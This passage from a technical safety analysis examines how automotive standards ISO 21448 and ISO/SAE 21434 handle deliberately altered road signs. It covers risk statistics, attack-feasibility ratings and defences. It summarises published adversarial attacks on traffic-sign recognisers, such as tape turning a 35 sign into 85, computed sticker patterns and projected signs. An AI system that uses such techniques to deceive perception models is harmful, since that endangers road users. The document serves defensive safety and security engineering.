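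Waymo did not treat the comparison with human drivers as decisive in the school-bus case either. Its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and then decided on a recall. The filing does not show how that rate compared with Waymo's.

Koopman and Widen propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, including a limit on overall risk. Other constraints could protect particular groups or require the car to obey traffic law. This leaves open who chooses the constraints and what happens when two of them conflict. Developers also could not perfectly meet a rule that the car must stop at every stop sign, so they would still need an acceptable rate of missing signs that are hidden by leaves or washed out by the sun. That rate would not excuse software that recognises a stop sign and rolls through it by design.

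## Whether a deliberately altered sign falls within ISO 21448

ISO 21448 excludes some deliberate acts, but the few short passages that determine whether it covers a deliberately altered sign do not mention altered signs. Using black tape to turn a 30 sign into an 80 is deliberate, unlike leaves or low sun hiding a sign, but the car may still behave just as it would in low sun.

### The exclusions and the overview table

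The table lists the relevant passages from ISO's 2022 text, including three rows of the overview that divides causes of accidents among standards.

| Passage | Result | Why an altered sign is an awkward fit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: "cybersecurity threats" | Outside ISO 21448 | ISO does not define the term |
| Scope: feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that "clearly violate the system's intended use" | Outside ISO 21448 | The person with the tape is not using the system |
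| Note on misuse: "use of the system with the intention to cause harm" | Does not count as misuse | The person acts on the sign, while somebody else uses the system |
| Overview: attacks "exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" | ISO/SAE 21434 | Nobody has entered the car's electronics |
| Overview: effects of the surroundings, including "passive infrastructure" | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others | The row makes no distinction between intact and tampered infrastructure |
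| Overview: foreseeable misuse by "other road participants" | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | ISO defines misuse as a way of using something |

Feature abuse seems to concern people who operate the car, such as a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. The 2019 text in BSI's edition defined it more narrowly, as intentional alteration of the system's operation, which hardly describes putting tape on a sign. Under the 2022 wording, one could argue that showing a camera a false sign violates the system's intended use, but that reading is strained because "intended use" refers to use by the driver or passenger.

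The exclusion of cybersecurity threats is harder to interpret. ISO 21448 takes its general vocabulary from ISO 26262, so readers have to look for a definition in the security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions that realise a threat scenario. A vulnerability is any weakness that an attack can exploit, and a missing requirement is one example of a weakness. If developers leave an uncommon sign off their list, they create an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448 and a weakness under ISO/SAE 21434. The weakness becomes a vulnerability once somebody can exploit it by putting up such a sign.

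On these definitions, an attack must threaten a cybersecurity property of something valuable, such as the integrity of data, but nobody has to break into the car. A false speed limit may compromise the integrity of the recogniser's output, yet the data are arguably intact, because the camera recorded exactly what was on the sign. ISO/SAE 21434 leaves systems outside the vehicle out of scope, although engineers may consider them, so it could apply to the recogniser but not to the sign.

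The definitions in ISO 21448, however, suggest that a deliberately altered sign is within scope. A scene includes traffic signs, and the definition of a triggering condition does not depend on how the condition arose. Tape that makes a classifier report a speed limit of 80 is therefore a triggering condition, just as low sun is, unless one of the exclusions applies.

In the row on misuse by other road participants, "misuse" must have a wider meaning than in ISO's definition, because pedestrians don't use a passing car. It could plausibly include stepping in front of a driverless car because it will stop. Holding up a fake stop sign is similar. If that is misuse, the note on intention would keep a prankster within ISO 21448 and exclude someone who wanted to cause a crash, even if both held up the same sign.

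If a manufacturer excluded altered signs from a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) to avoid these questions, the exclusion would not protect anyone on the road, because a car usually cannot tell that a sign is altered before reading it. The exclusion would also conflict with Koopman and Widen's argument in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that safety must include an acceptable response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces a vehicle out of its ODD.

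According to ISO's project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, the next edition still excludes feature abuse and cybersecurity threats.

### Six cases

| Case | What the text settles | What the reader has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti across a speed limit | It is part of the surroundings, so ISO 21448 applies | Very little, unless the painter wanted to mislead traffic |
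| A stolen stop sign | The missing sign is a condition of the scene | Whether a car with nothing to read has an insufficiency |
| A prankster changes 30 to 80 | The sign is passive infrastructure | Whether a prank is a cybersecurity threat |
| A stop sign on a T-shirt or an advertisement | People and objects near the road are part of the scene | Whether wearing the shirt to stop cars is misuse or an attack |
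| A pattern computed to mislead a recogniser | Lack of robustness is a weakness within ISO 21448 | Whether the exclusion of threats removes the pattern but leaves the weakness |
| A projected sign | No passage covers it directly | Whether the light is part of the surroundings, an external system or an attack |

Graffiti is the easiest case to classify. The painter acts deliberately but has no plan involving cars, so the act does not meet ISO/SAE's definition of an attack. An advertisement that happens to show a stop sign is just as clearly not an attack.

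When a sign has been stolen, the insufficiency is hard to find because the camera works perfectly and there is no sign to detect. It is in the requirements, as with the stop sign completely hidden by leaves. The thief's motive matters only if the thief removed the sign to cause a collision.

If a prankster tapes a 30 sign so neatly that people also read it as 80, the recogniser has correctly reported a number that has no legal force. The insufficiency is then in the specification, which allows any readable number to override a map. If the tape is crude, people still see 30 while the classifier reports 80, which is a performance insufficiency. In either case, it is unclear whether the prank is a threat, because ISO/SAE describes security analysis as studying adversaries "with malicious intent", and a prankster may have none.

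The exclusion fits the computed pattern best, because its maker has studied the recogniser and means to deceive it. Yet the standard's introduction lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as a cause of hazardous behaviour, and adds that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The 2019 text also had a term, "erroneous pattern", for an input that can trigger unintended behaviour. That term would have covered a computed pattern whatever its origin, but the 2022 definitions no longer include it.

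A projected sign leaves no paint, tape or panel behind. The overview assigns the impact of "external systems" to ISO 21448 along with other standards, and a projector might count as an external system. If a shop projects an advertisement containing a speed limit onto a wall, the case would probably fall under that row or the row on surroundings. If someone projects the same image to make cars brake, a reader can reasonably assign the case to ISO/SAE 21434.

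### Classifying by intent

One way to settle these cases is to treat accidents as safety problems and attacks as security problems. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define the two fields this way for AI in general in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, and they place attacks that cause a model to misclassify its input under security.

They mainly argue that accidents and attacks require different tools, and they illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short value calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if noise has changed the message, the two values will almost certainly differ. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who changes the message and then calculates a new checksum to match. To detect that, the sender and receiver need a code that depends on a secret key.

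Combining several frames of a sign, like using a checksum, protects against random errors. But tape looks much the same in every frame, so a false reading of 80 would pass. The closest equivalent to the secret key is information that a person at the roadside cannot change, such as a map.

Security organisations already treat altered signs as part of their field. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses a fooled traffic sign recogniser to illustrate attacks on AI in self-driving cars. But an analysis that separates security causes from other causes can miss altered signs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* lists misclassification and cybersecurity breaches as separate failure modes. Its causes of misclassification include ambiguous signs, and its breaches include unauthorised access and data tampering. A sign altered with tape could count as either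 an ambiguous sign or an attack, so an analyst working on one failure mode could leave it to whoever is handling the other.

The more serious problem is that an image doesn't show why someone altered a sign. Tape may be a repair, a joke or an attempt to cause a crash, and the recogniser receives the same pixels each time. If developers remove tape from their list of triggering conditions because someone might apply it maliciously, they also exclude tape that causes a misreading by accident.

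### Classifying by weakness

Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, instead start from the weakness in the system and treat an attack as one more thing that exposes it. They argue that neither standard deals with attacks on sensors, because the 2019 SOTIF text leaves out security and ISO/SAE 21434 concentrates on managing risk during development rather than on specific attacks. They consider SOTIF's concept of a performance limitation well suited to analysing these attacks.

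Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking that uses radar, cameras and lidar. They began with an ordinary safety analysis, using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), described earlier, and found 21 unsafe commands and 15 hazard scenarios. They then collected published attacks on these sensors, sorted them into 11 types by effect, and linked each type to the hazard scenarios it could cause. This produced 102 attack scenarios, including one in which a printed pattern prevents the camera from detecting a pedestrian.

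The researchers did not need a new list of hazards to include attackers, and an analyst studying traffic signs would not need one either. In the earlier STPA table, low sun made the recogniser report 80 in a 30 zone, and the analyst could add tape on the sign to that row as a second condition. The method covers only published attacks, though, and Shimizu and colleagues did not estimate how likely any of them were.

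They also built a simulator and tested radar jamming against a car approaching a pedestrian at 25 km/h. The car detected the pedestrian too late when it used only the jammed radar, but it stopped when it also used the camera. This suggests that a second source can help against an attack on the first, just as it helps against glare. For a taped sign, the second source would be the map, but the paper reports no tests with signs or printed patterns.

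Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, reach a similar position from the literature on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. They acknowledge that this research usually belongs to cybersecurity, but they connect it to three difficulties in SOTIF: rare scenarios, the complexity and diversity of driving systems, and AI algorithms whose outputs are uncertain and hard to explain. Malicious signs are part of the environment a car operates in, so in their view developers cannot overlook them.

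Yan and Yin suggest using adversarial patterns as test cases for SOTIF, including patterns that imitate bad weather or a failing sensor. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it is less useful for measuring risk, because a network may fail on a computed pattern that real rain would never produce. The proposal is also only an outline, with no experiment showing that it finds triggering conditions other methods miss.

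### Doing both analyses

A measure that protects against accidents can make an attack easier, which is a good reason not to rely on the safety analysis alone. Waiting for more detections before confirming that an object is real reduces random errors but takes time. In a simulation by Shimizu and colleagues, a car that needed two detections out of two crashed in fewer of the jamming tests than one that needed nine out of twelve, although it sometimes braked too early. A team looking only at false braking might choose the nine-out-of-twelve rule without noticing that it made the car less resistant to jamming.

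In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) analyse the same five neural-network weaknesses for both safety and security. They conclude that sensitivity to small input changes both causes accidental failures and enables attacks. The two analyses differ on other weaknesses. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, matter relatively little for safety but more for security, because an attacker can cause them on purpose.

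A sign recogniser that accepts a 5 mph limit on a motorway has a comparable weakness. The error might occur by accident once in many thousands of miles, but someone who knows about the weakness can cause the error in every passing car by altering a sign.

The ratings come from the researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge, not from incidents or an expert panel. Their safety analysis also follows ISO 26262 rather than Clause 6 of ISO 21448. The paper therefore supports the claim that the two analyses can share a starting point more strongly than it supports its particular ratings.

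Two analyses take more work than one, and each team may assume that the other is handling altered signs. ISO/SAE notes that coordination with other disciplines can help, but only in a general information clause that sets no requirements. The safety team could keep altered signs on its list of triggering conditions and design the car's response, while the security team studies who could alter a sign and how. The safety team should not include attacks in its statistical argument for release.

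### Why test statistics fail against an adversary

ISO 21448 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The validation targets calculated earlier rely on estimating that probability from test drives. The estimate assumes that dangerous events are independent and occur at a constant rate, but an adversary can break both assumptions.

Take the driverless fleet that passes 540,000 stop signs a day and misses one in a million. Suppose that a certain arrangement of stickers always makes these cars miss a sign, and that someone puts it on a sign that the fleet passes 50 times a day. If *a* is the share of passes at the altered sign, *q* the miss rate there and *p* the miss rate everywhere else, then:

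overall miss rate = (1 − a) × p + a × q

Here *a* is 50 ÷ 540,000, *q* is 1 and *p* is one in a million. One sign has raised the overall rate from one in a million to about 94 in a million. If one missed sign in a hundred has crossing traffic, the fleet now has a dangerous miss about every two days instead of every six months.

The release test could not have predicted this. Its 3 million passes without a miss showed that the overall rate was acceptable during the test. If nobody altered a sign in that time, *a* was zero and the test gave no information about *q*. A low value of *a* last year also doesn't limit its value next year, because *a* depends on what people decide to do. Anyone who learns of an alteration that causes misreadings can copy it onto other signs.

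Adding altered signs to the test helps less than it seems to, because the average error rate doesn't measure the chances of an attacker who can search for an alteration that works. If the car misreads only one of 10,000 possible arrangements of tape, a prankster who picks one at random has a 0.01% chance of success, the same as the average error rate. But an attacker with a copy of the recogniser can try arrangements on a computer until one works, which takes about 5,000 attempts on average, and then needs to tape only one real sign.

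Attackers can also adapt to what the manufacturer has tested. In simulations for *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), earlier kinds of false stop sign never made the car stop in ten trials each, while a new kind made it stop every time. A manufacturer that had tested only the earlier kinds would have found no failures.

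ISO/SAE 21434 avoids the problem by expressing risk in terms of an attack's impact and how easy it is to carry out. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), analysts can judge that ease from the time, knowledge, opportunity and resources an attacker needs, none of which depends on how often such attacks have happened.

Developers working under ISO 21448 can also use a qualitative acceptance criterion. For example, they could require that the car never raise its speed by more than 20 km/h based on the camera alone. This would limit the harm from a false 80 km/h sign, however often someone puts one up, but it would not help if the car failed to detect a stop sign.

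Mathematical guarantees can also replace frequencies in principle. Yan and Yin describe randomised smoothing, in which software classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p₁ and the next most common has at most p₂, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

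Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is about 1.16. If each of the three colours is measured from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from white to black is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is larger than R. So the guarantee in this example covers faint changes spread over the whole image, but not a piece of tape.

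### Vandalism with a measurable rate

Much deliberate damage to signs has nothing to do with cars' software. People spray their names on signs, cover them with stickers and steal them for decoration. Road authorities can count these signs in the same way as faded ones. The 7% of speed signs in Queensland that were obscured can't be used as a vandalism rate, because the figure doesn't show how many were damaged on purpose.

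The earlier method for partly hidden signs also works here, given a proper survey. Suppose 0.4% of stop signs have graffiti or stickers on them, and the developers allow these signs to account for half of the permitted one miss in a million. The car may then miss one vandalised sign in 8,000. Ignoring uncertainty in the survey, the car has to read about 24,000 vandalised signs without a miss to show this with 95% confidence.

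The rate will vary by district and can rise quickly, for example when one person paints the signs along a whole street in a night. Developers can allow for this by surveying the places where the car will drive and repeating the survey after release. This is the same kind of task as allowing for a snowy winter.

Deliberate alterations can therefore stay in the statistics as long as the people making them do not choose them according to how cars react. A teenager who covers signs with band stickers meets this condition, and so does a prankster who wants to amuse human drivers. The condition fails when somebody notices that a sticker made a robotaxi drive through a junction and puts the same sticker on ten more stop signs. The manufacturer may see only a sudden cluster of missed signs with similar stickers, and can no longer use the old vandalism rate to predict how many more misses will follow.

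## How ISO/SAE 21434 assesses an altered sign

When past rates can't be used to predict an attack, analysts using ISO/SAE 21434 combine its impact with its feasibility in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which produces a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5. Analysts must follow the standard's steps but can choose how to rate an attack. The standard's example methods can give a risk value of 5 or 2 for the same piece of tape on the same speed-limit sign.

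### Whether the analysis reaches the sign

A TARA examines one "item", the components that together perform a vehicle function. For sign recognition, these would be the camera, the recogniser and perhaps the map and the speed controller. The sign is part of the item's operational environment. Developers can write requirements for that environment, such as prompt repair of damaged signs, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not require the road authority to meet them.

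Analysts can still examine the case from inside the car. Whether tape compromises the integrity of data, the question raised earlier, then depends on which data they choose to protect, because the camera image is accurate but the speed controller receives the wrong limit. They could also protect authenticity. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes this as proof that information comes from its claimed source. Authenticity suits a taped sign well, since the road authority never set a limit of 80. An attack that hides a sign from the recogniser threatens availability instead.

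A recogniser's sensitivity to tape also meets the earlier definition of a vulnerability once somebody can exploit it, because a weakness can be any "characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", not only a defect.

Some teams may never perform a TARA. Developers first decide whether the item is relevant to cybersecurity, and if they decide it isn't, the standard requires no further security work. A team that thinks of attacks only as intrusions could easily decide that a camera without a network connection isn't relevant.

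### One speed limit, step by step

The table follows the seven activities listed in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026). The example is a car that adjusts its speed to the signs it reads.

| Activity | What the analysts do | Result for an altered 30 sign |
|---|---|---|
| Asset identification | Name what needs protection and describe the damage if it is compromised | The speed limit in use; the car speeds up to 80 on a residential street and hits a pedestrian |
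| Threat scenario identification | Say how the asset could be compromised | Somebody makes the recogniser report a false limit |
| Impact rating | Rate the damage from negligible to severe | Severe for safety |
| Attack path analysis | List the actions that lead to the damage | A person alters the sign, the recogniser reports 80, and the speed controller accepts it |
| Attack feasibility rating | Rate each path from very low to high | Depends on the method |
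| Risk value determination | Combine impact and feasibility | 2 to 5 |
| Risk treatment decision | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | Depends on what the manufacturer controls |

Analysts rate impact separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy. The safety rating comes from ISO 26262, so a severe impact here corresponds to the S3 rating for the same error in low sun. The four safety levels do not distinguish between harm involving one car and harm involving many. EVITA, an older European method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs also describe, has a higher safety level for fatal injuries involving several vehicles. That level would suit an altered sign, which can affect every car that passes.

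Breier and Hou advise analysts to keep the attacker's technique out of the threat scenario. Their advice is about attacks on a car's chips, but it also applies to signs. A numeral changed with tape and a computed pattern are then two paths to the same false speed limit. The standard's example of how to combine several paths is to take the highest feasibility rating among them, so the easiest path determines the risk.

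Breier and Hou also define when an easy path makes a harder one irrelevant. Let C(P) be the set of damage scenarios that path P can cause, and v(P) the list of demands it places on the attacker. Path P′ dominates path P if

C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and v(P′) ≤ v(P) for every demand on the list.

If tape alone can make the car adopt 80, the computed pattern adds nothing to the risk value until the manufacturer has dealt with the tape. This holds only if tape can cause all the damage that the pattern can. People might remove a badly taped sign within hours but overlook for months a pattern that resembles graffiti, so an analyst could reasonably list the longer exposure as a separate damage scenario.

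### Rating the effort

An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example approaches to rating how feasible an attack is. The most detailed, called attack potential, adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. The scale below comes from the annex, as reproduced by Breier and Hou, but the ratings in the last three columns are illustrative.

| Factor | Points | Numeral changed with tape | New computed pattern | Copy of a published pattern |
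|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several such items 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
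| Total | | 1 | 28 | 5 |
| Feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | High | Very low | High |
| Risk value at severe impact | | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The feasibility rating for tape hardly depends on the analyst's judgement. Even if the analyst rated the opportunity to alter a sign unobserved as difficult, the total would be 10 and the feasibility would still be high.

The new pattern's rating is much more sensitive to assumptions. If an expert needs one month instead of six, the total falls from 28 to 15, and the risk value rises from 2 to 4. The rating also depends on which published table is used. For up to six months, EVITA gives 10 points, while the annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives 17. With EVITA's points for time, the total is 21, the feasibility is low and the risk value is 3.

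Publishing the attack method has a larger effect than either. Breier and Hou show this for an electromagnetic attack on a car's start-up checks. The attack scores 27 points for the first attacker, who has to work out the method, and 11 for a follower with the published procedure and unlimited access to a unit. They recommend using the follower's score, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. Under this rule, a manufacturer could not keep a pattern's feasibility rating at "very low" on the grounds that inventing the pattern took half a year.

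However, a copied pattern may not work on another recogniser, and none of the five factors directly measures the chance of success. An analyst can add time for repeated attempts, but needs test results to know how many are likely. Breier and Hou similarly write that, for chips, a very low rating is a claim that the product resists the attack, even if nobody has checked. They also cite research from the industry that found attack-potential ratings inconsistent and the opportunity factor open to very different interpretations.

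### Rating the attacker's position

A simpler approach in the annex rates feasibility only by attack vector, meaning where the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for a local one, and very low for one that needs physical access. If analysts classify altering a sign as physical, tape and the computed pattern both have very low feasibility and a risk value of 2 at severe impact.

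The third approach uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general method for rating software vulnerabilities. It multiplies four values:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Here V is the attack vector, C the complexity of the attack, P the privileges the attacker needs and U any action required of a user. For a physical attack, V is 0.20. Tape has the values most favourable to an attacker for C, P and U (0.77, 0.85 and 0.85), which gives E ≈ 0.91. A computed pattern has high complexity (C = 0.44), which lowers E to 0.52. Anything up to 1.05 rates as very low, so every physical attack gets that rating, however easy it is.

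These approaches give a different rating from attack potential because they measure something else. The low rating assumes that the target is protected and that an attack damages one vehicle at a time. This is true of tampering with the electronics of a locked car, where physical access is a serious obstacle and each car needs a separate break-in. But a road sign stands in public, and one alteration reaches all the traffic on that road.

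Classifying an altered sign as "physical" is also debatable. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe the vector as the logical and physical distance between the attacker and the item, and the person who taped the sign may be in another city when the car arrives. But "network", "adjacent" and "local" don't describe light entering a camera either. Attack potential is the better choice for signs because its factors can at least distinguish an attack that takes five minutes and a roll of tape from one that takes six months in a laboratory.

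The choice also affects how thoroughly developers work. In another of the standard's examples, impact and attack vector together determine a cybersecurity assurance level from 1 to 4, which sets the rigour of the security activities. A physical attack with severe impact gets level 2, and one with moderate or major impact gets level 1. A team that rates the tape by its vector could therefore give it a low risk value and do less of the testing that might reveal the mistake.

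### What altered signs have done to real cars

In the best-known early experiment, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) used patterns that looked like graffiti to change how a neural network classified signs under various physical conditions. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled the recognition system of a commercial car in real driving. The researchers treated the system as a black box, designing the signs without access to its software.

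In 2020 the security company McAfee obtained a similar result with much less effort. It made a small change to a 35 mph sign with black tape, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated well past the limit. ENISA's *Cybersecurity challenges in the uptake of artificial intelligence in autonomous driving* (2021) describes this test and another in which a drone projected false signs that a Mobileye driver-assistance camera detected as real signs. Each of these tests showed that an attack could work on a particular system, but not how many other cars it would affect.

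Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, examined that question with four car models from leading brands in the United States. They estimate that these cars represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. They chose published attacks that hide a sign from the recogniser and had already worked on more than one academic model. They designed the attack patterns for stop signs and 25 mph signs using publicly available models, then tried them on the cars.

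The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the difference. Before the road tests, Wang and colleagues repeated three attacks on the models used in the original papers and got success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

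One attack succeeded every time against one function in one car, although its original paper had reported less than 20% success on unfamiliar models. A TARA concerns a specific item, so that car's manufacturer should rate the attack by its 100% success there, not by the 6.67% average across all the tests. The paper on these tests does not name the four car models, so any other manufacturer has to test its own system.

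#### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found that many of the failures likely occurred because the commercial systems stored a sign's type and position from the moment they detected it until the car had passed it. Ordinary tracking, by contrast, typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

Memory makes it much harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. It has the opposite effect on false signs, where one success is enough. Suppose the car has *n* independent chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds each time with probability *p*. Then:

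P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the results for ten chances.

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |

As in the Fraunhofer test, successive readings are not really independent, so hiding a sign is easier, and making a false one appear is less certain, than the table suggests. In a more detailed analysis that supports this, Wang and colleagues found that, after accounting for memory, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

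Changing a sign's numeral differs from hiding the sign or adding a new one. If the car keeps its first reading, a single early misreading as 80 may be enough to make it speed up. But if the car updates its reading whenever it gets a better view, the tape must also cause the misreading at close range. The attack feasibility rating could therefore differ between two cars with the same recogniser.

#### Trying to repeat a published attack

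In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, took the attacker's role and tried to reproduce a published method for designing stickers. They had the published code, expertise in both AI and security, and full access to the recogniser under attack.

In a repeat of the test under the original conditions, the stickers worked on 75.37% of altered images, close to the 77.53% in the original paper. With a different set of changes in lighting, viewpoint and similar conditions, the rate fell to 54.97%. In a further simulation, the rate fell from 70% to 35% in brighter images and to 23% when the viewing angle changed. With five kinds of change at once, including errors in the sticker's colour and position, it was between 7% and 18%.

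They then put printed stickers on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack still worked fairly well when the lighting changed, but small changes in camera angle or distance, which change continuously as a car moves, could make it fail. Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that such an attack on a real road would take considerable resources and knowledge, and that this lowers the threat.

These results support a low feasibility rating for that kind of computed pattern, but not for altered signs in general. Hamon and Junklewitz mention the argument that random changes to a sign might have a similar effect, and that an attack becomes less likely when an easier one achieves the same thing. In Breier and Hou's terms, the easier attack dominates. McAfee's piece of tape is a practical example, and applying it is no harder because a good sticker is difficult to design.

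### Four published assessments

Published risk assessments of false signs differ in what they rate and which parts of a TARA they complete.

| Source | Case | Assessment | Missing for a full TARA of an altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Altered signs and road markings | Medium to high impact, little spread to other vehicles | Feasibility rating and risk value |
| Hamon and Junklewitz | Stickers from one published method | Possible death; hard to carry out on a real road | Points for feasibility and a risk value |
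| Kühr and colleagues | Published attacks on cameras | Low feasibility and risk 2 for the 2018 graffiti-like patterns | Simple changes with tape |
| Abouelnaga and Jakobs | False speed limits sent by radio | Several risk levels under EVITA | Physical changes at the roadside |

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, come closest to the standard's procedure. They reviewed attacks on every stage of a car's image processing and rated them by attack potential. For the patterns by Eykholt and colleagues, they assumed several experts (8 points), full knowledge of the recogniser (11), an easy opportunity (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is 20, the minimum for low feasibility. With one expert instead of several, the total would be 18, which counts as medium feasibility and would raise the risk value from 2 to 3.

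They left time out of the calculation because most of the attacks in their review exploit properties of the hardware. Six months of work would add 17 points and reduce the feasibility to very low. They also replaced opportunity with the distance at which the original researchers had tested the attack. Distance is a sensible measure for a laser aimed at a moving car, but for a sticker, how long somebody can work on the sign unnoticed matters more.

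To combine impact *I* and feasibility *F*, each rated from 1 to 4, their risk table follows the formula

R = 5 × I × F ÷ 16, rounded to a whole number and never less than 1.

The formula printed in the paper has the 5 outside the rounding, which would allow only the values 1 and 5, so the table is the better guide. The table gives severe impact with very low feasibility a risk value of 1, while the example in ISO/SAE 21434 gives 2. Both are acceptable because the standard lets organisations define their own table. Risk values from two companies are therefore comparable only if both used the same table.

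Kühr and colleagues gave projected images the highest risk value, 5, because those attacks needed no knowledge of the recogniser and worked from a distance. Stickers that required full knowledge of the recogniser scored 2. This ranking is reasonable for the published research they reviewed, but a manufacturer that used their list of attacks as its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) would miss the easiest way to alter a sign.

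The speed-limit example by Abouelnaga and Jakobs has a different gap, because it concerns limits that roadside equipment transmits to cars, and EVITA excludes physical modification of that equipment. The easiest attack it rated was to fake traffic conditions so that the equipment transmitted a lower limit. This attack scored highest for feasibility, at 5, and taking control of the equipment scored lowest, at 1. The resulting safety risks were R5 and R1 on EVITA's scale, which runs from R0 to above R7. As with tape, the greatest risk came from an attack that feeds false information to a working system without breaking into it.

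ENISA considers the spread of the attack low because a changed sign affects only the cars that pass it, and notes that a road authority can restore a sign within hours of discovering the change. But the change may be hard to discover. If 1,000 cars with the same recogniser pass a sign each day and nobody notices the tape for three days, 3,000 cars could have misread it.

### Treatments within the manufacturer's control

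A manufacturer can't guard the signs, so most of its options concern how the car responds to a reading. It can avoid the risk of a false speed increase by not letting the camera raise the car's speed. This is stricter than the earlier rule, which requires the driver to confirm each increase. Neither rule helps when a stop sign is hidden.

Reducing the risk preserves more of the function. One measure is to train the recogniser on altered signs, but ENISA warns that this protects against only a limited set of attacks and can make the recogniser less accurate. ENISA also recommends using several sensors, though a second camera of the same kind would help little because it would photograph the same altered sign.

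Comparing the sign with a map makes the attack harder, because both sources must then give the same false limit. Under EVITA, when an attack needs several steps to succeed together, its combined feasibility equals that of the hardest step. If the attacker has to falsify the map as well as the sign, the rating can fall from high to very low. But an attacker can choose a road where the map is already wrong. At roadworks, for example, the map may still hold the permanent limit of 80, so somebody who changes a temporary 30 sign to 80 needs no access to the map. The very low rating is justified only if the car also protects itself where its map is out of date.

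Another option is to limit the damage by capping speed increases at 20 km/h, as suggested earlier. A false 80 sign would then take the car only from 30 to 50 km/h. In the earlier example of a child who steps out 15 metres ahead, the car would still hit the child at about 48 km/h. The impact rating therefore remains severe, and the risk value at high feasibility stays the same. On a road without pedestrians, the same cap might lower the impact rating.

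Signs could also authenticate themselves, for instance by sending a digitally signed radio message. ENISA lists sign authentication as an open problem, and Kühr and colleagues find that researchers have barely explored the security benefits of digital signalling. A carmaker could not introduce this alone, because road authorities would have to install and maintain the equipment.

Sharing the risk is similarly difficult. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a carmaker and its camera supplier can sign a formal agreement that divides the security work. The supplier might test the recogniser against altered signs while the carmaker limits how the car responds. The standard defines such agreements between customers and suppliers, and a road authority is normally neither. A carmaker can ask the authority to report altered signs, but it can't treat the request as a control until the authority has agreed and shown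 that it finds them in time.

### Retaining the rest

The manufacturer has to retain any remaining risk, and it must state that it is doing so. If it retains a risk on the basis of assumptions, it records the reasons in a cybersecurity claim, which it can monitor. For a Level 2 car, the claim might be that the driver will notice the wrong speed, that the road authority will repair altered signs within a few days and that no known alteration works on this recogniser.

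Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence. A driver may correct the car when the tape is crude, but not when it is neat enough to fool people too. Repair times vary between authorities. The third assumption requires tests on the actual car, because Wang and colleagues' results differed widely between systems. The rarity of past attacks would not be valid evidence, for the reasons given earlier.

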